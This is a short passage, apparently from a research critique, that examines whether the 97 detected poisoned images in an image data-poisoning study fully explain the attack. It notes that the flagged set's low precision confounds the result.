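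They conclude that the detected images account for nearly all of the attack. The second result shows that those 97 images were enough to sustain the attack without the others. The first result is less clear. At a precision of 3.3%, the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, and removing these may have helped end the attack. Retraining with only the 97 poisoned images removed would separate the two effects.
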